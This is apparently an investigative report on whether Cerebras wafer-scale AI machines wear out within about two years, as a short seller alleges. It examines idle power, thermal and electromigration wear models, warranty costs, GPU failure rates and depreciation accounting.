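A newer description seems to contradict this. gentic.news' *Cerebras Reengineers Mechanical Playbook for Wafer-Scale Chip Cooling* credits Cerebras with "flexible moving-pin interposers", which would be a different kind of connector and age differently. But the page is machine-written and cites a post on X by SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Xie and colleagues' article. PulseAugur's *Cerebras rethinks hardware design with advanced cooling and power delivery* traces the phrase to the same account.

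The details that gentic.news adds are unreliable. It puts the wafer's power at "850W+", about a thirtieth of the 25 kilowatts in SemiAnalysis's own article. It describes water jets striking the bare wafer, whereas Xie and colleagues describe a copper plate. It also places the moving pins between the wafer and the cooling plate, but a part that carries current from the board would be on the other side of the wafer. "Moving pins" may be a loose description of metal columns that shift inside rubber. It could also refer to a new part, but one phrase from a social media post is weak evidence that Cerebras has abandoned the elastomer.

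It is unclear which type of connector the CS-4 uses. Gear Live reports that the CS-4 has about half as many components as the CS-3, so Cerebras may have redesigned the connector too. It did not have to, because both machines use the same wafer, and a connector sheet that fit the CS-3's pads would presumably fit the CS-4.

If Cerebras did keep the old design, the contacts would produce much more heat at the higher power. Doubling the power at the same voltage doubles the current, and the heat produced in a contact rises with the square of the current. With Nelson's resistance limit, the sheet would give off up to 250 watts at the CS-3's 25,000 amperes and up to 1,000 watts at 50,000 amperes.

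## Does running idle chips near full power protect them or wear them out?

Two research papers that predate Culper's report support its figures for idle power. Both give the same percentages, and Culper may have taken them from there. Neither paper explains why the machines draw so much power when idle or examines whether it harms them.

### Measured idle power

*Massively scalable stencil algorithm* (Jacquelin, Araya-Polo and Meng, 2022) is the source of the CS-2 figure. It recorded the power of a CS-2 while the machine simulated waves travelling through rock for twelve and a half minutes. The baseline was 16.1 kilowatts, 70% of the 22.9-kilowatt peak. Jacquelin worked for Cerebras, and Araya-Polo and Meng for the oil company TotalEnergies, so Cerebras can't have considered the figure much of a secret.

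*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI processors by researchers at Harvard and Meta, measured the power draw of one CS-3 by adding up the readings from its nine power distribution units. The CS-3 idled at 80% of its rated power, compared with 20% for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs in the study, 30% for Intel's Gaudi and 40% for a machine from SambaNova, another maker of AI chips.

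Both teams measured the power draw of whole machines, including pumps and power supplies. According to a customer story from Synopsys, which supplied sensors for the WSE-2, the wafer alone draws about 20 kilowatts. That leaves about 3 kilowatts for everything else in a CS-2. If those 3 kilowatts never change, an idle wafer draws about 13 kilowatts, which is two-thirds of its maximum and most of the machine's idle power.

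High idle power can have causes other than dummy operations. Transistors leak current even when they do nothing, and the clock signal that synchronizes the cores uses power as long as it runs. GPUs save power by slowing their clocks and switching off idle parts. A chip without these features would also draw a lot of power when idle, though 80% of full power would be high even for such a chip.

One weak hint of dummy operations predates Culper's report. In November 2025, burnt-resistor, an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News, posted *Cerebras CS-3 wafer-scale 1e6 cores 125 PFLOPS 25kW (30kA)*, a set of notes on a video about the machine. According to the notes, the CS-3 runs dummy operations to keep its current from changing too quickly. That reason is electrical, and the notes contain nothing about cracking.

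Golden and colleagues also found that the CS-3 drew its full rated power both while reading a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and while writing the answer, which mostly involves moving data. Nvidia's GPUs fell to 50–60% of their rated power while writing the answer. Filler work could explain the CS-3's constant power draw, by making up the difference whenever the real work gets lighter. Golden and colleagues suggest instead that a Cerebras chip uses as much power to move data as to do arithmetic.

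### Wear from heating and cooling

Repeated heating and cooling bend solder joints back and forth until they crack. Engineers estimate how many cycles a joint can take with the Coffin-Manson relation, here in its simplest form:

N = C × ΔT⁻ⁿ

N is the number of cycles before failure. ΔT is the temperature swing, the difference between the hottest and coldest points of a cycle. C is a constant for the particular part, and n is an exponent that depends on the material. With n = 2, halving the swing gives four times as many cycles. The exponent is usually 1 to 3 for soft metals such as solder and about 6 to 9 for brittle materials such as silicon, for which halving the swing might give over a hundred times as many cycles.

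Dummy operations reduce the swings in a chip's temperature. How much hotter a chip is than its coolant is roughly proportional to its power. A CS-3 that drops from 100% to 80% of full power therefore cools only a quarter as much as it would if it dropped to 20%, as a GPU does. With an exponent of n = 2, its solder joints would survive 16 times as many cycles. With n = 7, a plausible value for cracks in the wafer itself, the factor would be about 16,000. If Cerebras was worried about fractures, dummy operations would be a very effective precaution.

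The relation fits the rubber connector less well because engineers developed it for metals that bend back and forth. Sliding wear may depend more on the total distance the contacts rub, but smaller swings reduce that distance too. The power modules and circuit board also presumably have plenty of ordinary solder joints, which the relation fits better.

### Wear from steady heat and current

A chip also ages when its temperature never changes. Electrons flowing through a thin metal wire push some of its atoms along with them, and over the years this can open a gap in the wire. This is electromigration. Black's equation gives the typical time until it breaks a wire:

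MTTF = A × J⁻ᵐ × e^(Eₐ/kT)

- MTTF is the mean time to failure.
- A is a constant for the wire's material and shape.
- J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-section.
- m is an exponent, often about 2.
- Eₐ is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the process depends on heat, in electronvolts (eV).
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 eV per kelvin.
- T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius figure plus 273.

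The last factor is the Arrhenius factor. It also describes many kinds of aging that have nothing to do with current, including slow changes in transistors and, at least roughly, the loss of springiness in rubber. To compare two temperatures, one divides one factor by the other:

speed-up = e^((Eₐ/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a common assumption for electronics, a part at 80 °C (353 kelvins) ages about four times as fast as the same part at 60 °C (333 kelvins). The exponent in the Arrhenius equation is about 1.4, and e^1.4 is about 4.

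Culper is right that running idle chips near full power increases this kind of wear. Dummy operations keep the chip's temperature and current higher than real idling would, and both shorten its life.

### A machine that is busy half the time

To compare the two kinds of wear, suppose a machine works half the time and waits the other half. Its coolant is at 25 °C, and its chip reaches 75 °C at full power. These temperatures are invented because nobody outside Cerebras seems to know the real ones.

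| | Idles at 80% of full power | Idles at 20% of full power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature when idle | 65 °C | 35 °C |
| Swing between busy and idle | 10 degrees | 40 degrees |
| Cycles before a solder joint fails (n = 2) | 16 times as many | (baseline) |
| Average speed of aging from heat (full power = 1) | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The dummy operations make the chip age about 43% faster from heat, so a chip that would have failed from heat alone after ten years would fail after seven. They also let the solder joints survive 16 times as many cycles.

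Whether dummy operations lengthen or shorten a machine's life depends on which part would have failed first. If the joints would have failed after one year and the wires after ten, dummy operations would extend the joints' life to 16 years and cut the wires' to seven, so the machine would last seven years instead of one. But if the joints would have lasted 30 years and the wires three, dummy operations would shorten the machine's life from three years to about two, which is what Culper alleges.

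Dummy operations can do only limited harm, however, because an idle chip running them is no hotter than a busy one and so should age no faster. They can at most halve the life that heat and current allow for a machine that is busy half the time, and shorten it by at most a tenth for one that is busy 90% of the time. If a heavily used Cerebras machine wears out after two years, almost all of that wear must come from real work, so the complaint should be about how hot the chips run under load.

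This matters because the customers who pay for speed presumably keep their machines busy. It also suggests a way to test Culper's theory. If dummy operations do the damage, lightly used machines should fail about as early as busy ones, whereas machines with an irregular workload should fail first if swings are the cause. A list of failed machines with their hours of use would help show which explanation is right. The next section covers what is known about failures.

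Cerebras could also settle much of this by releasing temperature data. According to Synopsys, the WSE-2 has temperature sensors and voltage monitors spread across it, which take readings as fast as possible and record the highs and lows. Golden and colleagues could get temperatures from the GPUs they tested, but not from the CS-3.

Even with those readings, the answer might differ between layers of the machine. In the connector, for example, dummy operations reduce the sliding that wears the contacts but keep the rubber warm, which makes it lose pressure sooner.

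### What liquid cooling changes

The coolant temperature is public for at least one machine, the one in Jacquelin and colleagues' test, where it rose from 23.6 °C at baseline to 25.6 °C at the peak. This two-degree rise is a poor guide to the temperature of the silicon, which is hotter than the water and heats and cools much faster. A bare wafer of this size and ordinary thickness weighs only about 80 grams. With 25 kilowatts going into it and no cooling, it would heat up by more than 400 degrees a second. The chip's temperature must therefore follow its workload within a second or so, too fast for the water temperature to show every change.

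In the same measurements, the CS-2's power changed by 6.8 kilowatts between baseline and peak. If it had idled at 20% of its peak, the change would have been 18.3 kilowatts, or 2.7 times as much, and the wafer's temperature swing would have been larger by about the same factor. Solder joints with n = 2 would then survive about a seventh as many cycles.

Colder coolant and a better cold plate help in different ways. In the example above, raising the coolant from 25 °C to 45 °C would bring the chip to 95 °C under load and make it age about three and a half times as fast, but its temperature would still swing by 10 degrees between busy and idle. Colder coolant therefore slows aging from heat but does not reduce the swings, as long as the machine stays on.

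With a cold plate that carries heat away twice as well, the chip would reach only 50 °C under load and age about six times more slowly than at 75 °C, and its temperature would swing by 5 degrees instead of 10. Better cooling therefore reduces both the wear from dummy operations and the need for them. A machine cooled as well as Cerebras claims should not need dummy operations unless the layers under the wafer are unusually sensitive or the operations serve a purpose other than keeping the chip hot.

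### Sudden changes in voltage

Burnt-resistor's explanation is at least as plausible as Culper's. Any path that carries current resists sudden changes in it, a property called inductance. When a chip suddenly demands more current, the voltage that reaches it dips by

V = L × ΔI/Δt

where V is the dip in volts, L the inductance in henries, ΔI the change in current in amperes and Δt the time it takes in seconds. A wafer that draws 25,000 amperes is an extreme case. Suppose that the inductance is only a trillionth of a henry and the chip goes to full power in a ten-millionth of a second. From 20% of full current, the demand rises by 20,000 amperes and the voltage dips by 0.2 volts, about a fifth of the supply. From 80%, it dips by 0.05 volts. The first dip would probably cause errors, and the chip could be designed to tolerate the second.

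Most processors have decoupling capacitors nearby, which store small amounts of charge to cover sudden demands. According to Burnt-resistor's notes, the CS-3 has none. If that is right, Cerebras would have good reason to keep the current from jumping. *Power integrity for waferscale AI with 400,000 cores*, an article in eeNews Europe, describes an Analog Bits detector for brief voltage glitches. Cerebras's first chip had 400,000 cores, so its engineers were probably watching for such glitches from the start.

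This explains filler work during short gaps better than it explains hours of it. When a chip runs out of work, it could lower its current gently over a thousandth of a second (1,000 microseconds) and keep it low, but it would have to raise the current just as gently when work came back. In a group of wafers that pass a model's intermediate results along, a message takes about 5 microseconds to travel from one CS-3 to another, according to Xie and colleagues. A wafer that took a thousandth of a second to raise its current would delay the rest of the group. Staying near full power therefore makes sense while a model is running, but much less sense overnight.

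The published measurements do not show whether the dummy operations are meant to keep the wafer warm or to steady the voltage. Golden and colleagues let the machine return to idle between the phases of a test, so it may have been idle only briefly. A reading taken after several hours without work would be more informative, and warming the coolant would be an even better test. Warmer coolant should reduce the number of dummy operations if they exist to keep the wafer warm, but should have no effect if they exist to steady the voltage.

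### Smoothing the load on the grid

Operators of GPU clusters also burn power on purpose, mainly to steady the site's power demand rather than to protect the chips. When tens of thousands of GPUs train a model together, they all calculate at the same time and then all pause to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that each GPU's power can fall from near its maximum to near idle during these pauses. Across a whole site, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the swings occurred at rates between once every five seconds and three times a second. Swings at certain frequencies can damage the shafts of power-station turbines by making them vibrate.

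One of their remedies is a program called Firefly, which monitors how busy a GPU is and runs unneeded matrix multiplications whenever the real work drops off. It can hold the GPU at full power and slows the real work by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200 has a similar feature in hardware, which keeps the chip's power from falling below a chosen share of its maximum. In a simulation with that minimum set to 90%, the feature raised energy use by 10.5%.

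*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes an even closer parallel. Its engineers wanted filler work to start only when power dipped, but their power readings were too slow for that, and the alternative meant rewriting much of their software. They chose filler that is always on and backs off when it interferes with real work. It can draw nearly 800 watts, or 78% of the GPU's 1,020-watt limit, and reduces speed by less than 3%. Cerebras may also have kept its chips busy because that is simpler than deciding when to stop.

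The GB200 feature also offers some support for Culper. According to Choukse and colleagues, it has a built-in lifetime counter "because its durability is limited", and how long it lasts depends on how often operators use it and how much extra energy it burns. Several of Choukse's co-authors worked at Nvidia, so this comes close to a chipmaker's admission that burning power wears out hardware. But the paper does not name the part that wears out. It also calls the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, which does not suggest that chips fail after two.

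The grid cannot be the original reason for Cerebras's high idle power, because Jacquelin and colleagues saw it on a single CS-2. Even if that machine had dropped to 20% of its peak, the swing would have been 18 kilowatts, about as much as six electric kettles use and too little for a power company to notice. The swings at a site with thousands of CS-3s could matter to the grid, but the operator would need filler only while the load was changing. NVIDIA explains in a technical post that its hardware holds an idle GPU at constant power for a while in case the work resumes, then lowers the power gradually and switches the filler off.

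Batteries or capacitors can also smooth power demand without heating the chip. Nvidia says its newer GB300 power supplies store 65 joules for each GPU and reduced peak demand on the grid by 30% in a test on a training job. Such storage covers dips lasting a fraction of a second, but it would not keep a wafer warm.

Whatever its purpose, the extra idle power costs little compared with the machine. A CS-3 that idles at 80% instead of 20% draws about 14 kilowatts more. If it is idle half the time, it uses about 60,000 extra kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $4,800 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Xie and colleagues put the price of a group of about 40 machines at over $20 million, or at least $500,000 each. Cerebras would have reason to spend 1% of that price each year even for a modest gain in reliability or speed. The extra power use is therefore not evidence that the wafers would crack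 without it.

Golden and colleagues calculate that a CS-3 uses as much energy per token as a group of 32 H100s when the CS-3 is busy 34% of the time, and less when it is busier, despite its idle power. A customer with steady work therefore has little reason to worry about electricity costs either.

### Twice the power in the CS-4

The CS-4 runs its WSE-3 chips at twice the clock speed of the CS-3. Xie and colleagues put the power of a rack with three wafers at 125 to 135 kilowatts. That is 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3, and the gap may be a little wider because Cerebras moved the pumps out of the rack. The Register estimates 120 to 140 kilowatts for the rack, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

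The CS-3's 23 kilowatts, spread over the wafer's 462 square centimetres, comes to about 50 watts per square centimetre. The CS-4 runs at 90 to 97. An H100 GPU uses up to 700 watts on a chip of about 8 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre, though some of that power goes to the memory beside the chip. The CS-3 therefore has a lower power density than the H100, and the CS-4 has about the same. This counts against the idea that Cerebras chips wear out because of heat in the silicon itself, but there is no similar comparison for the connector and the board behind the wafer.

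The CS-4 uses more power than the CS-3, but each of its wafer units also has twice the cooling, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If this means that the cold plate can carry away twice the heat at the same chip temperature, the wafer will be no hotter than before. A chip running at 85 °C instead of 75 °C would age almost twice as fast.

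The current is harder to compensate for. If it doubles along with the power, the wires on the wafer would last a quarter as long at the same temperature, according to Black's equation with m = 2. That may still be long enough, because chip designers normally make wires wide enough to last well beyond the chip's expected use. A wire that would have lasted 60 years would still last 15. But this depends on Cerebras having left that margin when it designed the WSE-3 for half the power.

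StorageReview reports that the CS-4's voltage converters are 100 times closer to the silicon than those on a typical server board. Shorter paths have less inductance and resistance, so the voltage should dip less for a given jump in current. If Cerebras runs dummy operations to steady the voltage, the CS-4 may need fewer of them.

The CS-4's idle power is not yet public. If a CS-4 wafer also idles at 80% of full power, it will draw about 35 kilowatts, about 1.5 times what a whole CS-3 draws at full load. ServeTheHome says each wafer unit has its own energy meter, so customers should be able to measure idle power without special equipment.

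## How long do Cerebras systems last in use?

No public list shows when each Cerebras machine started work and when it failed, though such a list would settle most of the argument. The public evidence consists of a few installations at research centres, the users' accounts that Culper gathered, and Cerebras's warranty figures, which are the most useful of the three. Cerebras spent heavily on warranty claims in 2024 and 2025, but much of that money must have gone on machines too new to have worn out in the way Culper describes.

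### The oldest machines

Research centres were among the first owners. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had a CS-1 in 2019, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had one in 2020. The University of Edinburgh and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center followed in 2021, and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich announced a CS-2 in 2022. No repair log from any of the five has turned up, nor has any report that one of their wafers failed.

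Pittsburgh replaced its two CS-1s with CS-2s in 2022, after little more than a year of use. Argonne and Edinburgh have also moved to newer models. These were upgrades, so they should not count as failures. They don't count in Cerebras's favour either, because we can't tell whether a machine retired after a year would have lasted three.

Even if a site kept the same machine for four years, the original wafer may not have lasted that long. Cerebras could have replaced it during a service visit, and the replacement might not have been made public, since computing centres announce new machines far more often than repairs.

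Most Cerebras hardware belongs to other owners. Cerebras states in its prospectus that one customer brought in 85% of its revenue in 2024, and that this customer and a related one brought in 86% in 2025. Culper's users may have seen hundreds of machines if they work for one of those two customers, but their experience is much weaker evidence if they work for a laboratory that owns two machines. ServerNews's account fits either case. Some owners may not know why a machine stopped, because Cerebras operates clusters for customers and handles the monitoring and hardware maintenance.

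There is one small sign that systems already sold were still working in mid-2026. Glancy Law's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, a law firm's page for shareholders, quotes Cerebras's June announcement that it was temporarily renting its own systems back from an existing customer to meet demand, which it would not have done if they were broken. But the quoted passage doesn't give the number or age of these systems, and they could have been a few months old.

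### What a user might mean by "failed"

A fault in a pump or power supply barely matters, because the CS-3 has spares. A fault in the connector or a power module is more serious, because the repair might mean taking out the whole engine block, though the wafer could go back into service afterwards. The wafer becomes unusable only if it cracks or has a fault that the spare cores can't cover.

The law firms apply Culper's figure to the chips, but a user mostly notices that a machine has stopped, and this can happen often even if the wafer is sound. Suppose that each of the 84 power modules has a 1-in-200 chance of failing in a given year. That would be respectable for a single part, but the chance that at least one of the 84 fails within the year is

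1 − 0.995⁸⁴ ≈ 34%.

If one dead module were enough to stop the machine, it would stop about every two and a half years on average, though its wafer might last ten. The 1-in-200 figure is invented. The claim that Cerebras systems fail after about two years is different from the claim that their wafers do, and users' accounts support the first much more readily.

### Two ways to last two years on average

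An average life of two years also leaves open when the failures happen. In the simplest model, a machine is equally likely to fail in any month, however old it is. Engineers call this a constant failure rate. It suits faults that strike by chance, and a two-year-old machine that still works is as good as a new one. With an average life of two years, the share of machines that have failed by age t, in years, is

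1 − e^(−t/2).

The other model describes wear. Hardly anything fails at first, and then most of the machines fail within a fairly short period, much as car tyres do. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution for this. It has a scale, which sets roughly when the failures come, and a shape, which sets how tightly they bunch together. (A shape of 1 gives the constant rate again.) With a shape of 4 and a scale of 2.2 years, the average life is also two years, and the share that has failed is

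1 − e^(−(t/2.2)⁴).

| Age | Failed, constant rate | Failed, wear-out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 39% | 4% |
| 18 months | 53% | 19% |
| 2 years | 63% | 49% |
| 2.5 years | 71% | 81% |
| 3 years | 78% | 97% |

Culper says heat and current damage the chips gradually, which implies something like the wear-out column. The range of 1.5 to 2.5 years that Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman report also implies this. The wear-out model has 62% of machines failing within that range, compared with only 19% under a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, the range would be an odd way to describe how long the machines last.

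If an operator has 40 machines and they fail at a constant rate, the operator replaces about 20 a year from the start and can keep spares. If the machines wear out instead, the operator loses about two of the original machines in the first year, 18 in the second and 19 in the third. With so few failures in the first year, the operator might well order more machines.

Many products also have a higher failure rate in their first few weeks or months because of bad parts or poor assembly. Manufacturers try to catch these early failures by running each new machine hard before it ships, which they call burn-in. According to Evertiq's *Flex and Cerebras scale AI supercomputer production in California* (2026), the contract manufacturer Flex has enlarged its burn-in area for the CS-3. Early failures are a poor guide to how long the surviving machines will last, but they can be expensive.

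### What Cerebras spends on repairs

When Cerebras sells a machine, it sets aside the amount it expects to spend on repairs and replacements under the warranty (a warranty provision). Levi & Korsinsky point out that these provisions rose nearly sevenfold, from about $538,000 in 2022 to about $3.633 million in 2023. Total revenue roughly tripled over the same period, from $24.6 million to $78.7 million, according to Cerebras. The provisions grew from 2.2% of revenue to 4.6%.

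That increase may not mean that the machines became less reliable. The $3.633 million is exactly the balance with which Cerebras began 2024, so the law firm is probably quoting the money left in the warranty fund at the end of each year rather than the yearly charge. That balance can grow simply because more machines are under warranty.

The later figures in Cerebras's prospectus are more striking.

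| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | 212.0 | 358.4 |
| Added to the warranty fund | 41.2 | 21.0 |
| Used for claims | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| Claims as a share of hardware revenue | 13% | 8% |
| Left in the fund at year-end | 17.0 | 9.4 |

Large computer makers typically spend a few percent of their sales on warranty claims, so 13% and 8% are high. The hardware that Cerebras sold in 2025 cost it about $184 million to make, excluding the warranty charge. The $28.6 million used for claims would have paid for roughly one new machine for every six it sold that year. Cerebras presumably replaced fewer than that, since many claims would have been for repairs.

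Cerebras's cash-flow statement lists the 2024 warranty charge as $12.5 million instead of $41.2 million, without an explanation, though the two figures for 2025 agree. The 2024 claims would have paid for about one machine for every four or five sold if the smaller charge is correct, or one for every three or four if the larger one is.

The $27.8 million that Cerebras used for warranty claims in 2024 is the best public evidence that its machines have had reliability problems. But the claims came too early to fit Culper's theory well. Cerebras's entire revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million, so even replacing every machine it sold that year would have cost less than the 2024 claims. Much of the bill must therefore have come from machines under two years old, unless Cerebras was still honouring warranties on a surprising number of machines from before 2022. Failures soon after installation would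 explain this, as would a high failure rate that stayed constant with age. So would a single design fault that Cerebras had to correct in one big customer's machines, since one customer provided 85% of its 2024 revenue.

Cerebras also seems not to have expected claims this large. It entered 2024 with $3.6 million in the fund and used nearly eight times that amount during the year. Some of the claims were on machines sold during 2024, for which it would have set money aside at the time of sale, but the gap is still very wide.

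Warranty claims barely rose in 2025, although hardware revenue grew by 69% and many more machines were presumably under warranty. Cerebras also expects lower warranty costs on new machines. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), the filing on second-quarter results, gives a warranty charge of $8.4 million for the first half of 2026, or 5.1% of hardware revenue, down from $9.0 million, or 6.4%, a year earlier. The charge is based on the company's own forecast, and its forecast for 2024 seems to have been poor.

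If the machines wear out after two years, the cost of replacing them should have appeared in 2026. The machines sold in 2024 were on average about 18 months old at the start of the year and two years old by the middle of it. Under the wear-out model, 30% of them would have failed in those six months. They had cost between $96 million and $125 million to make, depending on which warranty charge is right, so replacing that 30% would have cost roughly $29 million to $37 million. Cerebras had only $17.8 million available for claims of every kind, made up of $9.4 million left from 2025 and $8.4 million it added, so it either did not expect that many failures or did not expect to pay for them.

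The second possibility is plausible because the warranty on many of those machines may have run out. Under the one-to-two-year warranties in the June 2024 draft filing, a machine that wore out at 25 months would have cost Cerebras nothing and would not have appeared in the figures. The 2026 prospectus gives a range of one to five years, and Cerebras would be foolish to guarantee its wafers for five years if it knew they failed after two. But it has not disclosed how many machines have the longer warranties, and a single five-year contract would be enough to extend the range to five years.

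Warranty figures will also become less useful, because Cerebras now keeps more of the machines it makes. Hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 from $96.8 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The machines Cerebras keeps have no warranty, so when one fails in its data centres, the company counts the cost as part of the general expense of running the service.

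### Most of the machines are young

Cerebras said in August 2026 that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during the year, with new lines at three contract manufacturers. Evertiq reported that capacity at Flex's plant in Milpitas, California, should grow about sevenfold. Output may grow more slowly than capacity, but if it grows at anything like this pace, most Cerebras machines will be new.

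Sales figures support the same conclusion. If Cerebras's 2024 sales were spread evenly over the year, hardware more than two years old when Culper published made up less than 30% of the value of everything Cerebras had sold since the start of 2022. The machines in its own data centres are newer still. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $23 million in all of 2024.

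Suppose a company makes 100 machines in 2024, 200 in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. At the end of 2026, the three groups are on average 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 years old. The table gives the number that would have failed by then under four assumptions. The last row uses the same Weibull shape as before, with the scale increased to give an average life of five years.

| Assumption | Failed from 2024 | Failed from 2025 | Failed from 2026 | Share of all 1,300 |
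|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, average life 2 years | 71 | 106 | 221 | 31% |
| Wear-out, average life 2 years | 81 | 39 | 3 | 9% |
| Constant rate, average life 5 years | 39 | 52 | 95 | 14% |
| Wear-out, average life 5 years | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |

If the machines wore out after two years, more than 90% of them would still be working. Cerebras could truthfully announce this, and it would seem to refute Culper's claim. Even more machines could have failed by now if their average life were five years but they failed at a constant rate. The overall share of failures is therefore weak evidence of how long the machines last. The number of failures among the 2024 machines would be much stronger evidence, because either 81 or 4 of them would have worn out. Cerebras could publish that number for each year of manufacture without revealing anything about its design.

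Culper's range could also be too low because the machines were new. The oldest CS-3s were at most about two and a half years old when Culper published, so any that had failed by then had lasted no longer than that. If Culper arrived at its range by asking users how old their machines were when they broke, it would have got a low figure however reliable the machines were. For example, if machines with a constant failure rate and an average life of five years were all installed two and a half years ago, about 39% of them would have failed by now, at an average age of 14 months. The second-hand accounts do not make clear how Culper arrived at its range.

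The same problem affects the "millions of system hours of production hardening" that Feldman mentioned in August. Three million hours is about 340 machine-years. If machines failed at a constant rate, that would be enough to distinguish an average life of two years, which would produce about 170 failures, from one of five years, which would produce about 70. Feldman would only have to add the number of failures. But if the hours came from 685 machines in their first six months, wear-out at two years would have caused about two failures and wear-out at five years probably none, a difference no one could distinguish from chance. Hours from machines more than 18 months old would be much more informative, but Feldman did not say how many of the hours came from such machines.

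The hours can show that Cerebras has had the chance to find and fix common faults, which is roughly what "hardening" means. The flat warranty bill in 2025 is consistent with that.

### How often GPUs fail

Cerebras's customers could buy GPUs instead, and GPUs break too. The published rates differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things.

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and another 72 on the memory inside the GPU package. At that rate, there would be about 9 such interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. But Meta was counting interruptions to training, and some of those GPUs may have worked again after a reset, so the share that failed permanently was probably lower.

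Meta's engineers used a broader measure in a study of two research clusters, presented in 2025. They counted hardware and system faults that interrupted a job on a server with eight GPUs, including faults in the network and other parts. One cluster had 6.5 failures for every thousand days that a server ran, and the other had 2.3. On the first cluster, a server failed every five months on average. Technicians repaired the servers and put them back to work, so this rate doesn't mean that they wear out in five months.

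University of Illinois researchers counted error messages in a 2025 study of the Delta supercomputer, which has 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. The H100s had about three times as many memory errors per GPU as the older A100s over the same amount of time. At worst, most of these errors make a user lose some work, and a chip can log many of them and still last a long time.

None of these figures is fairly comparable to Culper's two years, which seems to mean the time until a chip permanently fails. The Llama 3 figure comes closest. If each of those 220 interruptions had destroyed a GPU, the GPUs would last about 11 years on average at that constant rate. This comparison favors the GPUs in one respect, because Meta's training run lasted less than two months and could not have revealed wear that sets in after two or three years.

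One Cerebras machine also does the work of many GPUs. Golden and colleagues compared the CS-3 with a group of 32 H100s, which would have about three interruptions a year at the Llama 3 rate. A CS-3 that failed at random every two years would be interrupted about a sixth as often, so even Culper's figure might be tolerable for a customer who cares mainly about interruptions. But each failure could cost more, because the owner of the GPUs would replace one chip out of 32, while the owner of the CS-3 might have to replace most of a machine worth at least $500,000.

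## What useful life did Cerebras report, and how much profit depends on it?

Cerebras lengthened the useful life in its accounts by about as much as Culper reportedly claims. The longer life probably added between 3 and 8 percentage points to its gross margin in the first half of 2026. The change should matter more in later years, because Cerebras now earns most of its revenue from machines it owns.

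### Two filings, two ranges

The draft filing of 17 June 2024 contains accounts for 2022 and 2023, and the prospectus of 13 May 2026 contains accounts for 2024 and 2025. Both include a note that lists useful lives by category.

| Asset category | June 2024 draft | May 2026 prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| "Computer equipment" | 1.5–3 years | No longer listed |
| "Data center and computer equipment" | Not listed | 3–5 years |
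| "Furniture and fixtures" | 3 years | No longer listed |
| "Machinery and equipment" | 7 years | 7 years |
| "Leasehold improvements" | Useful life or remaining lease, whichever is shorter | The same |

Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman give both ranges as useful lives for "data center equipment", a category that the 2024 draft did not have. The 3 to 5 years is an accounting estimate in the prospectus for a class of equipment that presumably includes ordinary servers too, though ServerNews presents it as a claim about the chips.

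The law firm also calls the extension "sudden", but the two documents are 23 months apart. Cerebras changed auditors in between, from BDO to KPMG in November 2025. It says it had no disagreement with BDO over accounting. It disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls from that period, but they concerned revenue, inventory, equity administration and computer systems, not equipment lives.

Cerebras's depreciation confirms that it uses the longer lives. At the start of 2026 it owned data centre and computer equipment that had cost $277.4 million. Depreciating that equipment over three years, the top of the old range, would have produced a charge of about $46 million over the next six months. Cerebras reported only $42.6 million for everything it owned, including what it bought during those months. Some older machines may already have been fully depreciated, but the average life must still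 be longer than the old range allowed for most of the equipment.

### Why the range might have changed

The note in the prospectus does not explain the change. It includes a sentence, absent from the 2024 draft, saying that revisions may result from "changes to plans, demand, or strategy" for the company's inference business (running trained models for customers). These are commercial reasons, and the sentence doesn't mention test results or failure records.

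The new category name explains part of the difference. Racks, cooling units and power equipment can outlast several generations of processors, so adding them to the class would raise the top of the range but not the bottom. The assets that Cerebras used to depreciate over 18 months have either left the category or now have a useful life of at least three years.

The arrival of a newer machine, the CS-3, could explain more of the change. The 2024 draft's accounts end in December 2023, three months before Cerebras announced the CS-3, so the company knew its CS-2s would soon be out of date. By 2026 most of its equipment was new. But the CS-4 came out only three months after the prospectus, so the same reasoning should have made Cerebras cautious about the CS-3's useful life.

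Cerebras also changed how it used its own machines. A machine's useful life ends when its owner expects to stop using it, even if it would run for longer, so 18 months is correct for a company that uses a machine for 18 months and then sells it. In 2023 Cerebras moved $11.9 million of its own equipment back into inventory, presumably to sell, and had only $12.5 million of property and equipment left at the end of the year. In 2025 it moved $26.5 million back, a small amount compared with the $437 million it still held at year-end. By then most of its equipment was for a cloud service, where a machine is supposed to stay in place for years.

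The agreement with OpenAI fits this explanation closely. According to the prospectus, Cerebras provides computing capacity for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend that to five at most. A company that buys machines to serve such a contract would expect to use them for three to five years.

Longer experience is a weaker explanation for the longer useful life, because the two more years of records Cerebras had by 2026 covered a period of unexpectedly high warranty claims. If the records still justified a longer life, the company could easily have said so.

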